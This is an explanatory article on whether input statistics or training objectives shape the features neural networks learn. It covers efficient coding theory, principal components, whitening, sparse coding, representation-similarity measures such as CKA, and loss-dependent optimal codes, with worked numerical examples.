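# Do data statistics or training objectives decide what features a neural network learns?

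## The question and how to test it

A neural network is a computer program built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies signals from the layer below by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's output is close to what its designers specified. The designers do not specify what the inner layers should compute, but researchers have found units that respond to edges, textures or faces in networks trained on photographs, and patterns of activity that correspond to particular people, emotions and programming concepts in networks trained on text.

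The statistics of the data and the training task could both shape these internal features. In images, for example, neighbouring pixels usually match, sky usually lies above ground, and wheels usually come with cars. The task rewards the network for capturing some information about the input but not the rest. How much each contributes is a practical question as well as a scientific one, because an engineer who wants a network to learn a different feature needs to know which of the two to change.

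### The same photographs, four tasks

Suppose a network is trained on a million photographs. When it processes one of them, each layer produces a list of numbers, one per unit. These numbers are the network's *representation* of the photograph. A *feature* is a property of the input, such as redness or the presence of a car, that is tracked by a unit or by a direction in the representation (a weighted combination of units). The *input distribution* is how often each possible photograph, and each combination of its parts, occurs in training. If nearly every car in the photographs stands on asphalt, that is a fact about the input distribution, and it doesn't depend on the task the network is trained to do.

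The *target* is the output a network is trained to produce, and the *loss* is the formula that measures how far the network's actual output is from the target. Together they make up the *objective*. The same million photographs can be used with at least four different objectives.

| Task | Target | Typical loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the photograph | Pixels hidden from the network | Squared error, averaged over pixels |
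| Match two crops | The representation of another crop of the same photograph | A penalty when matching crops get dissimilar representations or different photographs get similar ones |
| Name the object | The label "car" | Minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label |
| Match a caption | The representation of the photograph's own caption | The same penalty as for crops, with captions in place of second crops |

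Different information is useful for each objective. The bakery wall fills thousands of pixels and the lettering on its sign only a few dozen, so errors on the wall dominate a pixel loss. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) argues that pixel losses in general steer networks towards whatever explains most of the variance in the input, often texture and local detail. For crop-matching, designers usually alter the crops at random, for instance by shifting their colours. If the car is red in one crop and purple in the other, its colour can't help the network match them, and the same is true of any other property that the alterations scramble. To name the object, the network has to recognise the car but doesn't need its colour or the bakery. If the objective uses a caption such as "my first car, outside Martin's, 1987", the lettering on the sign becomes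 useful.

An experimenter can therefore vary three things separately: the inputs, the target and the form of the loss. Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, changed the target while keeping the photographs and the basic loss. They compared SimCLR, a crop-matching method, with CLIP, OpenAI's caption-matching method. Both minimise

loss = −log [ exp(s(z, z₊)/τ) / Σₙ exp(s(z, zₙ)/τ) ]

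where z is the representation of a photograph, z₊ that of its partner, s the cosine similarity between two representations, and τ a constant. The sum runs over the partner and a set of non-matching examples. For SimCLR the partner is another altered view of the photograph; for CLIP it is the caption.

In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the loss instead. They kept CLIP's photographs and captions but replaced its loss with one computed separately for each photograph–caption pair. After they attached the network to a language model, its average accuracy on questions about images was 40.8%, down from 41.4% with CLIP's original loss. That is a small effect, but two networks can reach the same accuracy with different features.

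### What labels and captions add

In the first two tasks, the target comes from the photograph itself. People provide labels and captions, which can include facts missing from the pixels, such as the year or whose car it was. Switching from pixels to captions therefore changes what training rewards and also adds new information. Photographs alone have a distribution p(x), while photographs with captions have a joint distribution p(x, y). The conditional distribution p(y | x), which links captions to photographs, belongs to the target.

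The content of the captions matters a good deal. Santurkar and colleagues distinguish captions that describe a picture from captions that complement it, as those on photo-sharing sites tend to do. When trained on 100,000 examples from either of two web collections, CLIP learned features that worked less well on new classification tasks than SimCLR's, even though CLIP also had the captions to learn from. CLIP's features worked better than SimCLR's when the training data came from COCO, whose annotators were told to describe the important parts of each scene. After a captioning model rewrote the web captions, CLIP trained on them performed as well as CLIP trained on COCO.

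Under the definitions used here, this is an effect of the objective, because the captions are the target. Anyone who uses "data" for everything in the training files will call it an effect of data. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the term so broadly that it describes even training on human preferences as a way of shaping the data distribution. Some of the disagreement over whether data or the objective decides what a network learns is therefore about whether labels count as data or as part of the objective.

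Crop-matching also relies on outside knowledge, because whoever chooses the crops decides what the network should ignore. A crop of a cat is still a picture of a cat, but *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) describes a medical scan where the crop cuts away the tumour. Training the network to match the two views then teaches it to discard information about the tumour, which a doctor needs.

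### Two positions, and two further causes

The argument that data statistics decide features starts from compression. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that networks reach a low loss by compressing their training data, and that one good way to compress data is to represent the process that generated it. That process is the same whichever task a designer picks, so capable networks should learn much the same features. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis makes a stronger claim, which Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) summarise in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. It holds that representations grow more alike as networks grow larger, even between vision and language, which suggests a shared statistical model of reality. Controlled comparisons give some support to the argument for data. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) includes 25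 networks with the same architecture and training images, each trained on a different visual task. The study measured how widely other networks share each dimension of a representation, and found that no single design choice, including the objective, accounted for the sharing.

The opposing argument is that objectives decide, because a network has finite capacity and training does not reward it for encoding information that does not lower its loss. *Different representation learning objectives recover distinct latent structures* (2026) reports an example using linked psychological measurements of teachers and children. An objective that rewarded agreement between teacher and child recovered the correspondence between them more strongly, while one that rewarded the organisation of behaviour recovered clearer behavioural types. Neither objective recovered both equally well. In vision, *Objectives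 Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) found that networks with different architectures and similar objectives resembled each other more than networks with the same architecture and different objectives.

Both explanations can be right about different features. They lead to different predictions when a network's task changes but its inputs stay the same. If data statistics decide what the network learns, most of its features should remain, whereas if the training objective decides, features that don't help with the new task should weaken or disappear.

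Architecture complicates the test because some features are present before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images of large letters composed of small copies of another letter. They could identify either letter from an upper layer of a network with random weights more than 60% of the time, against 4.3% by chance. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) found something similar in data from particle detectors. In all 16 combinations of architecture and task, using an untrained network's features instead of always guessing the most common class improved classification more than then training the network did.

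The other complication is learning dynamics, the path the weights take during training. Many settings of the weights can fit the training data equally well but compute their answers differently, and which one a network reaches depends partly on what it learned first.

### What "decides" can mean

A fair test changes one factor, holds the rest fixed and compares the resulting features, but holding the rest fixed is hard. Santurkar and colleagues gave CLIP and SimCLR the same image network, photographs and image alterations, and still could not remove every difference. For example, CLIP needs a separate network for text and had half as many non-matching examples. Small mismatches can outweigh the effect under study. When both methods used CLIP's usual, milder alterations instead of SimCLR's, average accuracy on new tasks fell by 10% for CLIP and 50% for SimCLR, so a careless comparison would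 have attributed to captions a benefit that came from image processing.

The conclusion also depends on how much the experimenter changed each factor. Large collections of web photographs are much alike. If swapping one for another changes the learned features little, while switching the training target from pixels to captions changes them a lot, that doesn't show that data matter less in general. Training only on photographs of forests would be a stronger test of how much the data matter.

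Then there is the matter of what to compare. A feature may be *present*, in that someone could recover it from the representation; *prominent*, in that it accounts for much of the variation in activity; or *used*, in that the network's output depends on it. These come apart. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on strings of 32 ones and zeros to report two features. The easy one was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether four other digits had an odd or even sum. The networks learned both perfectly, and the output needed both equally. To measure prominence, the researchers predicted the representation from the feature and took the share of variance explained:

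R² = 1 − (squared error of the prediction) / (total variance of the representation)

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output and the hard one only around 5%. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A change in a feature's prominence may therefore reflect difficulty or learning order and be weak evidence of what the task requires.

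A network can also represent features that don't help with its task. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes an experiment that trained networks on examples which all shared the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. The researchers could sometimes still decode it from the networks' representations. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use and usability* that decoding shows only that information is available in a usable format. To get evidence that a network uses a feature, researchers have to intervene by altering the activity that carries it and checking whether the output changes as expected.

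### The measuring tools

A *linear probe* tests whether a feature is present in a network's representations. The experimenter freezes the network, records its representations of many inputs and fits a linear classifier or regression that predicts the feature from them. The probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. Belinkov reviews several baselines without recommending a single one, including a probe on an untrained copy of the network and a probe trained on randomly shuffled labels, which can succeed only by memorising. A linear probe misses information that a linear formula can't read or that is in a different layer. For a pixel-reconstruction network, Shekhar and colleagues raised the accuracy of a probe for object class from 67.7% to 70.1% by letting it read every layer instead of only the last. The same change slightly lowered the accuracy for two crop-matching networks.

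*Regression from one network to another* doesn't require a list of features. It fits the best linear map from network A's representations to network B's and measures the share of B's variance that the map predicts. The result depends on direction, because a network that encodes colour and shape can predict one that encodes only colour, but not the other way round. The score can be high even when A lacks a feature that B uses, if that feature accounts for little of B's variance.

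*Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares how two networks arrange the same inputs. For each network, the linear version takes the dot product between the representations of every pair of inputs, having first subtracted the average representation. This gives two square tables, K and L. CKA is the cosine similarity between them:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. A score of 1 means that the tables are identical up to scale. Rotating a representation or reordering its units changes nothing, which is sensible, because the numbering of units is arbitrary. Stretching some directions more than others does change the score.

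That sensitivity can make CKA misleading. Suppose two networks both encode colour and shape as independent features of equal size, but one copies colour onto a hundred units and the other copies shape onto a hundred. Regression predicts either network perfectly from the other, yet their CKA is about 0.02. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that CKA can tend to zero even between networks that compute the same function.

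Crowding causes a similar problem, and it affects regression too. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, studied networks that use overlapping patterns to represent more features than they have units. If two networks pack the same n features into m units in unrelated random ways, and m is much smaller than n, both scores fall to roughly m/n. A thousand shared features in a hundred units would score about 0.1, although the features remain recoverable so long as few are active at once. In their simulations, pairs of networks that shared only some features could score higher than more tightly packed pairs that shared all of them. CKA can also indicate similarity that isn't there when the inputs are few relative to the units, as *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) notes.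 Researchers disagree about how best to calibrate such scores.

*Nearest-neighbour overlap* measures only local structure. For each photograph, the experimenter lists the k photographs with the closest representations in network A, does the same in network B, and records the fraction that appears on both lists. The score is the average of these fractions over all photographs. If the red car's ten nearest neighbours in the two networks share six photographs, it contributes 0.6. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measure compares which photographs are neighbours and ignores how far away they are. Two networks can therefore agree on every neighbourhood and still arrange the neighbourhoods differently. A high score also doesn't identify the feature behind the agreement, since both networks may have grouped the red car with other cars or with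 other red things.

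## How input statistics alone can produce features

If input statistics decide what a network learns, features should appear even when the network has no labels, captions or other outside task to learn from. Neuroscientists had a theory of how this could happen, called *efficient coding*, long before anyone trained a large network on photographs. It holds that a system with limited capacity encodes its usual inputs as well as that capacity allows. Neuroscientists developed it to explain eyes and brains, but the argument applies to any system that receives more input than it can pass on.

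### Redundancy and limited capacity

Natural input is very predictable. Attneave (1954) demonstrated this in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception* with a guessing game. He divided a simple picture, a black ink bottle on the corner of a brown desk against a white wall, into 4,000 cells. People guessed the colour of each cell in turn until they were right. Blind guessing would produce about 4,000 errors, but the six players made between 13 and 26. Most errors fell on contours, where the colour changes, and especially on corners, where a contour changes direction. The players could predict the other cells from those they had already seen, which made these other cells *redundant*. Attneave estimated that the picture was at least 97.5% redundant.

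Attneave also argued that a brain needs this redundancy. He used an estimate that the human retina has at least four million cones, the receptors for colour and detail. If each is either firing or silent, they can form at least 2^4,000,000 patterns, too many for any brain to have a separate response to each. Nearly all of those patterns look like random static, which people rarely see. To show what an input without redundancy looks like, he had two airmen colour a grid of 19,600 cells black or white according to a table of random numbers. The result looks like an even grey texture, because people take in its average properties and ignore the individual cells.

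In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, the physiologist Barlow (1961) proposed that sensory relays, where one set of nerve fibres passes signals to the next, recode messages to reduce their redundancy while losing little information. In his simplified model, a pathway's capacity depends on the number of fibres, the number of time slots per second, and the average number of impulses per fibre. Only the last can vary, so an efficient relay represents the most common inputs with the outputs that use the fewest impulses.

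Barlow's smallest example has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. Both inputs are usually silent, and B hardly ever fires without A. With some made-up frequencies, the cheapest code that loses no information looks like this:

| Input | Frequency | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fires | 80% | Neither fires |
| A alone | 10% | X alone |
| A and B | 9% | Y alone |
| B alone | 1% | X and Y |

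The inputs use 29 impulses per 100 time slots and the outputs 21. Fibre X fires exactly when A and B differ, a feature that neither input fibre carried and that comes from the frequencies in the second column. If A and B each fired 10% of the time but independently, the rarest input would be both firing together, and the code with the fewest impulses could copy A to X and B to Y. The rule and the capacity limit are the same in both cases, and only the input distribution differs.

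### The quantity to maximise

Barlow measured information with *entropy*, the average surprise of a message in bits:

H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log₂ P(z)

Price and Gavornik (2022), in *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System*, give the example of an alphabet of four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/12. Its entropy is 1.73 bits per letter, compared with 2 bits if all four letters were equally likely. A code that uses two binary digits for every letter therefore wastes capacity. A code that uses one digit for the most common letter, two for the second most common and three for each of the others averages 1.75 digits per letter.

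Barlow left noise out of his model. With noise, stripping out all redundancy is risky, because redundancy is what allows a receiver to detect and repair errors. Price and Gavornik explain that researchers now usually state the goal as maximising the *mutual information* between the input X and the representation Z:

I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X)

The first term measures how much the representation varies across all inputs. The second measures noise, which is how much the representation still varies when the input stays the same. The difference is the number of bits the representation carries about the input. Input statistics affect this difference through H(Z), because how often each representation occurs depends on how often each input does.

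In efficient coding, the optimal encoder maximizes I(X; Z) within a capacity constraint. Without the constraint, a system with unlimited, noiseless units could copy its input, leaving nothing to explain. Different constraints lead to different features, as three classic derivations show.

### Few units: principal components

Suppose the constraint is the number of units. Write the input as a list of pixel values x, shifted so that each pixel averages zero. The *covariance matrix* C records how pixels vary together: its entry for pixels i and j is the average of xᵢxⱼ over all inputs. A single unit computes a weighted sum z = w·x, where the weights w have total length 1. The variance of its output is wᵀCw. If the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and the unit adds noise of variance σ², then

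I(X; Z) = ½ log₂(1 + wᵀCw / σ²)

The most informative weights are therefore those that give the output the most variance. Maximising wᵀCw while holding the length of w at 1 leads to the equation

Cw = λw

Its solutions are the eigenvectors of C, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance of the input along that direction. The first unit learns the eigenvector with the largest λ, the second learns the one with the next largest, and so on for the remaining units. These directions are the *principal components* of the data, and they are the linear features that reconstruct the input with the least squared error.

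If two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, their principal components are their sum, with variance 1.9, and their difference, with variance 0.1 (with both weight vectors scaled to length 1). A system with one unit should encode the sum, which represents the brightness the pixels share and keeps 95% of the variance.

The principal components of real photographs, however, don't look much like the features in a brain. *Simple cells* in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond to an edge at a particular place and angle. Olshausen and Field (1996) computed the principal components of 8 × 8 patches of natural scenes and found that they did not give a full set of features resembling these cells. The components spread across the whole patch because the correlation between two pixels depends mainly on the distance between them, not on their position. The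 eigenvectors of a matrix of such correlations are close to waves that run from one side of the patch to the other.

### Noisy units: whitening and smoothing

The second derivation, for the retina, describes an image by its *spatial frequencies*, measured in light–dark cycles per degree of visual angle. Low frequencies carry broad shading and high frequencies carry fine detail. In natural scenes the power R(f) at frequency f falls off roughly as 1/f², so shading dominates.

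Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, treats the retina as a linear filter that multiplies each frequency by K(f), and looks for the filter that minimises

E = ∫ |K(f)|² R(f) df − β ∫ log |K(f)|² df

The first term is the total power of the output, which should be kept low. The second term lowers the total when the filter preserves more information, and β sets the balance between the two. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to |K(f)|² is zero at every frequency, so R(f) − β/|K(f)|² = 0. That gives |K(f)|² = β/R(f), and since R(f) is proportional to 1/f², |K(f)| must be proportional to f. The filter therefore amplifies fine detail by exactly enough to offset its lower power in natural scenes. The outputs are no longer correlated with one another, and their power is the same at every frequency, like that of white light, so engineers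 call this operation *whitening*.

For the two pixels, whitening divides the sum by √1.9 and the difference by √0.1. It therefore amplifies the difference, which a system with one unit would discard, over four times as much as the sum.

Whitening works well only if the input is clean. Light arrives in random packets, and the resulting noise has about equal power at all frequencies, so a filter that rises with f amplifies it most where the signal is weakest. Atick and Redlich (1992), in *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, argue that the need to suppress this noise limits how far the retina can whiten. In the simplified version in Atick's review, a smoothing filter M(f) comes first and whitening second, and together they multiply each frequency by

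√β · M / √( M²(R + N²) + N₀² )

where N² is the power of the noise that arrives with the light and N₀² is the power of the noise added inside the retina. At low frequencies R is much larger than either, M cancels out, and the filter whitens as before. At high frequencies M is small, N₀² dominates the denominator, and the filter follows M, which means that it smooths.

In bright light, this produces units with an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround, like many retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. In dim light, noise is larger relative to the signal, so smoothing dominates and the surround fades. Atick found the same change in measurements from cats and monkeys, and in bright light the measured filters whitened natural scenes at low frequencies. A later test only partly supported the theory. *Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace*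 (2016) reported that the cells' output falls off less steeply with frequency than natural scenes do, but is not flat. It also found evidence that the cells transmit only the top principal components.

Whitening also doesn't determine a unique set of features. If outputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, any rotation preserves both properties, and each rotation corresponds to a different set of features. Correlations between pairs of pixels are therefore not enough to determine which set a network learns.

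### Few active units: sparse coding

Contours involve many pixels at once, so pairwise correlations miss much of their structure. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field found a way to use it. They described each patch of an image as a sum of features:

patch(x, y) ≈ Σ_b h_b w_b(x, y)

Here w_b is a small picture that stays the same for all patches, and h_b is the activity of unit b, which differs from patch to patch. The capacity constraint is on activity. A code is *sparse* if only a few units are strongly active at a time. Training looks for the features and activities that minimise

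cost = Σ [ patch(x, y) − Σ_b h_b w_b(x, y) ]² + λ Σ_b f(h_b)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, summed over pixels. The second penalizes activity, and the constant λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparseness. A common choice for f is the absolute value of h_b. For the same total power, this penalty is lower when a few units are very active than when many are moderately active.

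The procedure alternates between two steps. It first holds the features fixed and finds the activities that minimize the sum of the error and the penalty for each patch. It then holds those activities fixed and changes each feature slightly to reduce the remaining error, averaged over many patches. It must also limit the size of the features, because otherwise they could grow indefinitely while the activities and the penalty shrank towards zero.

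On natural images, this procedure produces features that are confined to one place, have a definite orientation and respond to a limited band of spatial frequencies, much as simple cells do. This is because describing a short edge with waves that cover the whole patch takes many waves, which have to cancel one another everywhere else. A single feature with the right position and angle can represent most of the edge, and its activation stays near zero for most other patches. Efficient coding doesn't always mean using fewer units. Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues (2019), in *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, note that the best match to V1 came from using more features than the input has effective dimensions.

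This explanation is still incomplete. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (*Convex Efficient Coding*, 2026) point out that nobody knows under what conditions sparse coding produces these edge filters, known as Gabor filters. They also note that similar filters appear in networks trained on a very different objective, recognising objects.

### Eleven layers without labels

Edges are much simpler than faces or cars, and most work on efficient coding has stopped at the early stages of vision. Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, tested whether the same principle could produce more complex features. They trained an 11-layer network one layer at a time, without labels or backpropagation, the usual method of sending error signals back from the output to adjust earlier layers.

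Each layer applies nine fixed filters to every channel of its input: eight wavelets, which are short wave patterns that respond to edges at eight orientations, and one filter that blurs. It then discards the sign of the wavelet responses and keeps their strength. A colour photograph has three channels, so the first layer's filters produce 27. The layer then mixes these channels using weights, which are the only part of the network that comes from the data. To compute the weights, average each channel over the image, calculate the covariance of these averages across images, and take the top principal components. The next layer applies the nine filters to this compressed output. Every second layer also halves the height and width of the image, so deeper layers respond to larger areas.

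After the network was trained on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, its early layers responded to edges and colours and its later ones to textures, shapes and objects. To test whether these features meant something to people, the researchers took the 50 channels with the highest variance in the last layer. For each channel, they searched a million photographs for those that produced the highest and lowest activity. Participants saw 24 photographs from one extreme and two other groups, one from each extreme, and had to choose the group that matched the 24. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

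| Network | Accuracy of human observers |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% |
| Principal components in the last layer only | 60% |
| Principal components in every layer | 87% |
| Supervised, on a million labelled photographs | 96% |

The second row shows that principal components do not make every set of signals easy to recognise. When they were applied only once, at the end, participants did worse than with the untrained network. The gain appeared only when each layer compressed the output of layers already fitted to photographs. Participants also recognised high-variance features faster than low-variance ones, although the correlation was modest (0.37).

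Passi and colleagues then used the networks to predict brain activity. Their data came from eight people who had each viewed about 10,000 photographs in a brain scanner. They used linear regression to predict the response at each point in the visual cortex from the activity of a network layer, and tested the predictions on held-out photographs. Networks trained only by efficient coding predicted responses in higher visual areas much better than untrained networks. Adding training on object labels improved the predictions further, but only from the sixth layer up.

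The benefit of efficient coding over ordinary supervised training depended on the amount of data. With one photograph from each of 1,000 categories, networks trained with efficient coding before learning the labels predicted brain activity better than networks that learned the labels from a random start. With ten photographs per category, both kinds of network predicted it about equally well.

Another experiment tested whether the early features were useful for a task that had not shaped them. The researchers froze up to five layers after efficient coding and trained the rest to classify objects. Accuracy fell only slightly, whereas freezing five layers with random weights reduced it a lot. Shuffling the values within the learned weights before supervised training removed the advantage, so it came from the particular directions that efficient coding had found. This is good evidence that input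 statistics can supply the features in the lower half of an object-recognition network. The evidence is weaker for the upper half, and Passi and colleagues say that efficient coding alone is not sufficient for strong classification or brain prediction.

### Natural images and noise

If features come from regularities in the input, removing the regularities should remove the features. This can be shown mathematically for principal components. When pixels are independent and have equal variance, as in Attneave's random grid, every direction is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix with the same eigenvalue, so no feature captures more variance than any other.

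Badger (2022), in *Depth and Representation in Vision Models*, reports a similar comparison for a network trained in the ordinary way. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, formed wavelet-like filters in its first layer when it learned to classify ImageNet photographs, but not when it learned to classify 10,000 images of random noise. Badger also reconstructed images from the activity in each layer. When the noise-trained network processed a photograph of a Tesla coil, the reconstructions from its middle and deep layers looked like the noise it had trained on.

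Efficient coding would predict this result, but the comparison changed both the images and the labels. ImageNet's labels describe its photographs, while Badger assigned the noise images to 100 classes at random. The network trained on noise could therefore only memorise each image's label, which might have prevented edge filters from forming whatever the images looked like. Separating the two explanations requires training on natural photographs with random labels.

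### What the designers supplied

The 11-layer network also learned less from its data than the list of its features suggests. Its wavelets already responded to edges, so the edge features in its early layers are not evidence that compression produces edge features. Olshausen and Field's experiment is better evidence for that, because their features could take any shape. On the human test, the untrained network scored 18 points above chance and the efficient-coding network scored 37, so the architecture provided about half of the above-chance accuracy before any learning.

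The choice of photographs matters too. People chose the 1,000 categories that ImageNet's images illustrate, and the photographers usually pointed the camera at the labeled object. The network never saw the labels, but objects that people care to name probably account for more of the variation in ImageNet than in what a person sees on an ordinary walk.

Compression is itself an objective. Principal component analysis has a target, which is the input, and a loss, which is squared error. Efficient coding only lacks a target from outside the input. Passi and colleagues chose principal components over other efficient codes, such as whitening and sparse coding, partly because of a theory that higher stages of vision should devote more resources to more variable features. This choice can greatly affect which features result. For the two neighbouring pixels, principal component analysis keeps their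 sum, while whitening amplifies their difference. Changing the loss can also change the features in other ways, even when the target is still the input.

Barlow later decided that he had overemphasized compression. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), he pointed out that the two human optic nerves contain about two million fibres while V1 alone has around a billion neurons, so redundancy probably increases on the way into the cortex. He also argued that a compressed code is a poor basis for learning, because each neuron helps represent many different events, which makes it hard to count accurately how often any one of them occurs. He still thought that a brain needs to discover the statistical structure of its input, but concluded that the best code depends heavily on what the brain will use the information for.

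Price and Gavornik cite a common objection to efficient coding, which is that information theory treats every bit as equally valuable, while animals need some information more than the rest. A frog, for example, needs to find flies more than it needs an economical summary of the whole scene. Barlow's original paper included a similar idea as a separate hypothesis, that sensory relays detect "passwords", the particular stimuli that trigger an animal's responses. He didn't think it conflicted with redundancy reduction. He also acknowledged that reducing redundancy would hinder some tasks, such as controlling the size of the pupil, which seems to require the average light level that a redundancy-reducing code tends to subtract.

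## How efficient codes change with the loss

A frog's need to find flies suggests that efficient coding should keep the input statistics and the capacity limit but not treat every bit as equally valuable. *Bayesian efficient coding* (Park and Pillow, 2026) sets out a general theory that does this. The theory has separate terms for the input distribution and the loss, so one can fix the inputs, change the loss and calculate how the best code changes.

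### Four ingredients

In Park and Pillow's definition, an efficient code depends on:

- an input distribution P(x);
- an encoding model P(z | x, θ), which gives the probability of each representation z of an input x and has adjustable parameters θ, such as weights;
- a capacity constraint C(θ) ≤ c, such as a cap on the average number of nerve impulses;
- a loss L, which scores what the representation leaves uncertain about the input.

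The remaining uncertainty takes the form of a *posterior* distribution, P(x | z, θ), which gives the probability of each possible input once the representation is known. By Bayes' rule it is proportional to P(z | x, θ) P(x), so it depends on the input distribution as well as the encoder. The best code uses the parameters that minimise the expected loss

L̄(θ) = ∫ P(z | θ) L( P(x | z, θ) ) dz

within the capacity constraint. The formula scores the posterior for each representation and averages the scores by how often each representation occurs.

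Barlow's theory is the special case in which L is the entropy of the posterior. The expected loss is then H(X | Z), the average remaining uncertainty about the input. Mutual information is symmetric, so it equals H(X) − H(X | Z). H(X) depends only on the inputs, so minimising the expected loss maximises mutual information. Researchers call the resulting code *infomax*. Neuroscientists often treat infomax as the safe choice when nobody knows what an animal needs the information for. Park and Pillow find no justification for this, because a code that maximises information can do badly under other losses.

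### One input distribution, three best encoders

Their main example has an input with two independent parts, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. An encoder adds noise to each part, and the uncertainty that remains follows from

1/σ²_posterior = 1/σ²_prior + 1/σ²_noise

The first encoder transmits only one part, with a noise variance of 1.01, leaving standard deviations of 1 and 10. The second adds noise with variances of 4.17 and 96.08 to the two parts, leaving 2 and 7. The third adds noise with a variance of 33.33 to both parts, leaving 5 and 5. Lower scores in the table are better.

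| Standard deviations left | Product (sets the entropy) | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | **10** | 11 | 101 |
| 2 and 7 | 14 | **9** | 53 |
| 5 and 5 | 25 | 10 | **50** |

Each loss is minimized by a different encoder, although the input distribution is the same. Entropy depends on the product of the uncertainties about the two parts because halving either uncertainty removes one bit, however large it was. The first encoder transmits 3.3 bits, against 2.8 and 2.0 for the others, but conveys nothing about the second part of the input. Under summed variance, the second part alone adds 100 to its loss, twice the third encoder's total loss.

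Park and Pillow make the same point with a multiple-choice exam. One student can always rule out two of the four answers but has to guess between the other two, and so scores 50%. Another picks the right answer 80% of the time but, when wrong, has no idea which of the other three is right. The first student scores lower despite having learned slightly more, 1 bit per question against 0.96.

Neither example holds capacity fixed. Park and Pillow chose the encoders by hand, so the examples show only that the ranking of given codes depends on the loss. They separately determine, for linear encoders, whether the best code at a fixed capacity also depends on the loss.

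### When decorrelation is costly

The linear encoder takes weighted sums of its inputs, adds noise, and has a cap on the total power of its outputs. Inputs and noise are Gaussian, with covariance matrices Q and R. The loss is Σ σᵢᵖ, where the σᵢ are the posterior's standard deviations along its principal axes. As p approaches 0, minimising it becomes equivalent to minimising entropy. At p = 2 it is the mean squared error, and as p grows the largest uncertainty counts for more and more. With enough power to encode every direction, and when Q, R and the weights share the same eigenvectors, the best outputs have a covariance proportional to

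(QR)^(p/(p+2))

At p = 0 the exponent is zero, which gives the whitening that Atick derived for the retina in bright light. For larger p, the outputs are correlated.

One of Park and Pillow's illustrations uses two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, like the two neighbouring pixels considered earlier, and noise with the same correlation and a tenth of the variance. Their formulas give these results:

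| p | Correlation between outputs | Uncertainty left about the pixels' sum, relative to their difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (infomax) | 0 | 19 times as large |
| 2 | 0.90 | 4.4 times |
| 4 | 0.96 | 2.7 times |

Whitening gives the sum and the difference equal power, even though the sum varies more and has more noise. That leaves a precise estimate of the difference and an imprecise one of the sum. When the loss is entropy, precision about the difference makes up for imprecision about the sum. When the loss penalizes large errors heavily, it is better to give the sum more power, which makes the outputs at least as correlated as the pixels. The infomax code carries almost twice as many bits as the code for p = 4, but its loss at p = 4 is nearly four times as high.

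When every output has equally strong noise, the best outputs for natural images are still partly whitened, though less so as p increases. This loss of whitening has a different cause from Atick and Redlich's limit, which comes from noise in the light. In Park and Pillow's model, full whitening is not the best code for squared error even when noise is negligible.

### The blowfly's eye

Many neuroscientists regard a 1981 study by the biologist Simon Laughlin as the first experimental confirmation of Barlow's theory. Laughlin measured how often different contrasts occur in the blowfly's natural surroundings, and recorded the responses of large monopolar cells, neurons in the fly's eye that encode contrast. A cell with a limited number of distinguishable response levels transmits the most information if it uses all of them equally often. Its response to a contrast should then match the fraction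 of natural contrasts that are lower, and Laughlin's measurements were close to this prediction.

Park and Pillow reanalysed his data with a loss of |x − x̂|ᵖ, where x̂ is the best estimate of the contrast x from the cell's response. Under infomax, the size of an error doesn't matter. At p = 1/2, an error four times as large only doubles the loss. The best code gives each contrast response levels in proportion to its frequency raised to the power 1/(1 + p). If one contrast is eight times as common as another, it gets eight times as many levels per unit of contrast under infomax, four times as many at p = 1/2, and twice as many under squared error.

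The curve for p = 1/2 fitted best, with a root-mean-square error of 0.015 over ten measured points, compared with 0.051 for infomax. The newer theory has some advantage in this comparison because it has an exponent to adjust and infomax does not. The researchers tried no exponents between 0 and 1/2. The result also depends on measuring the stimulus as contrast instead of raw light intensity.

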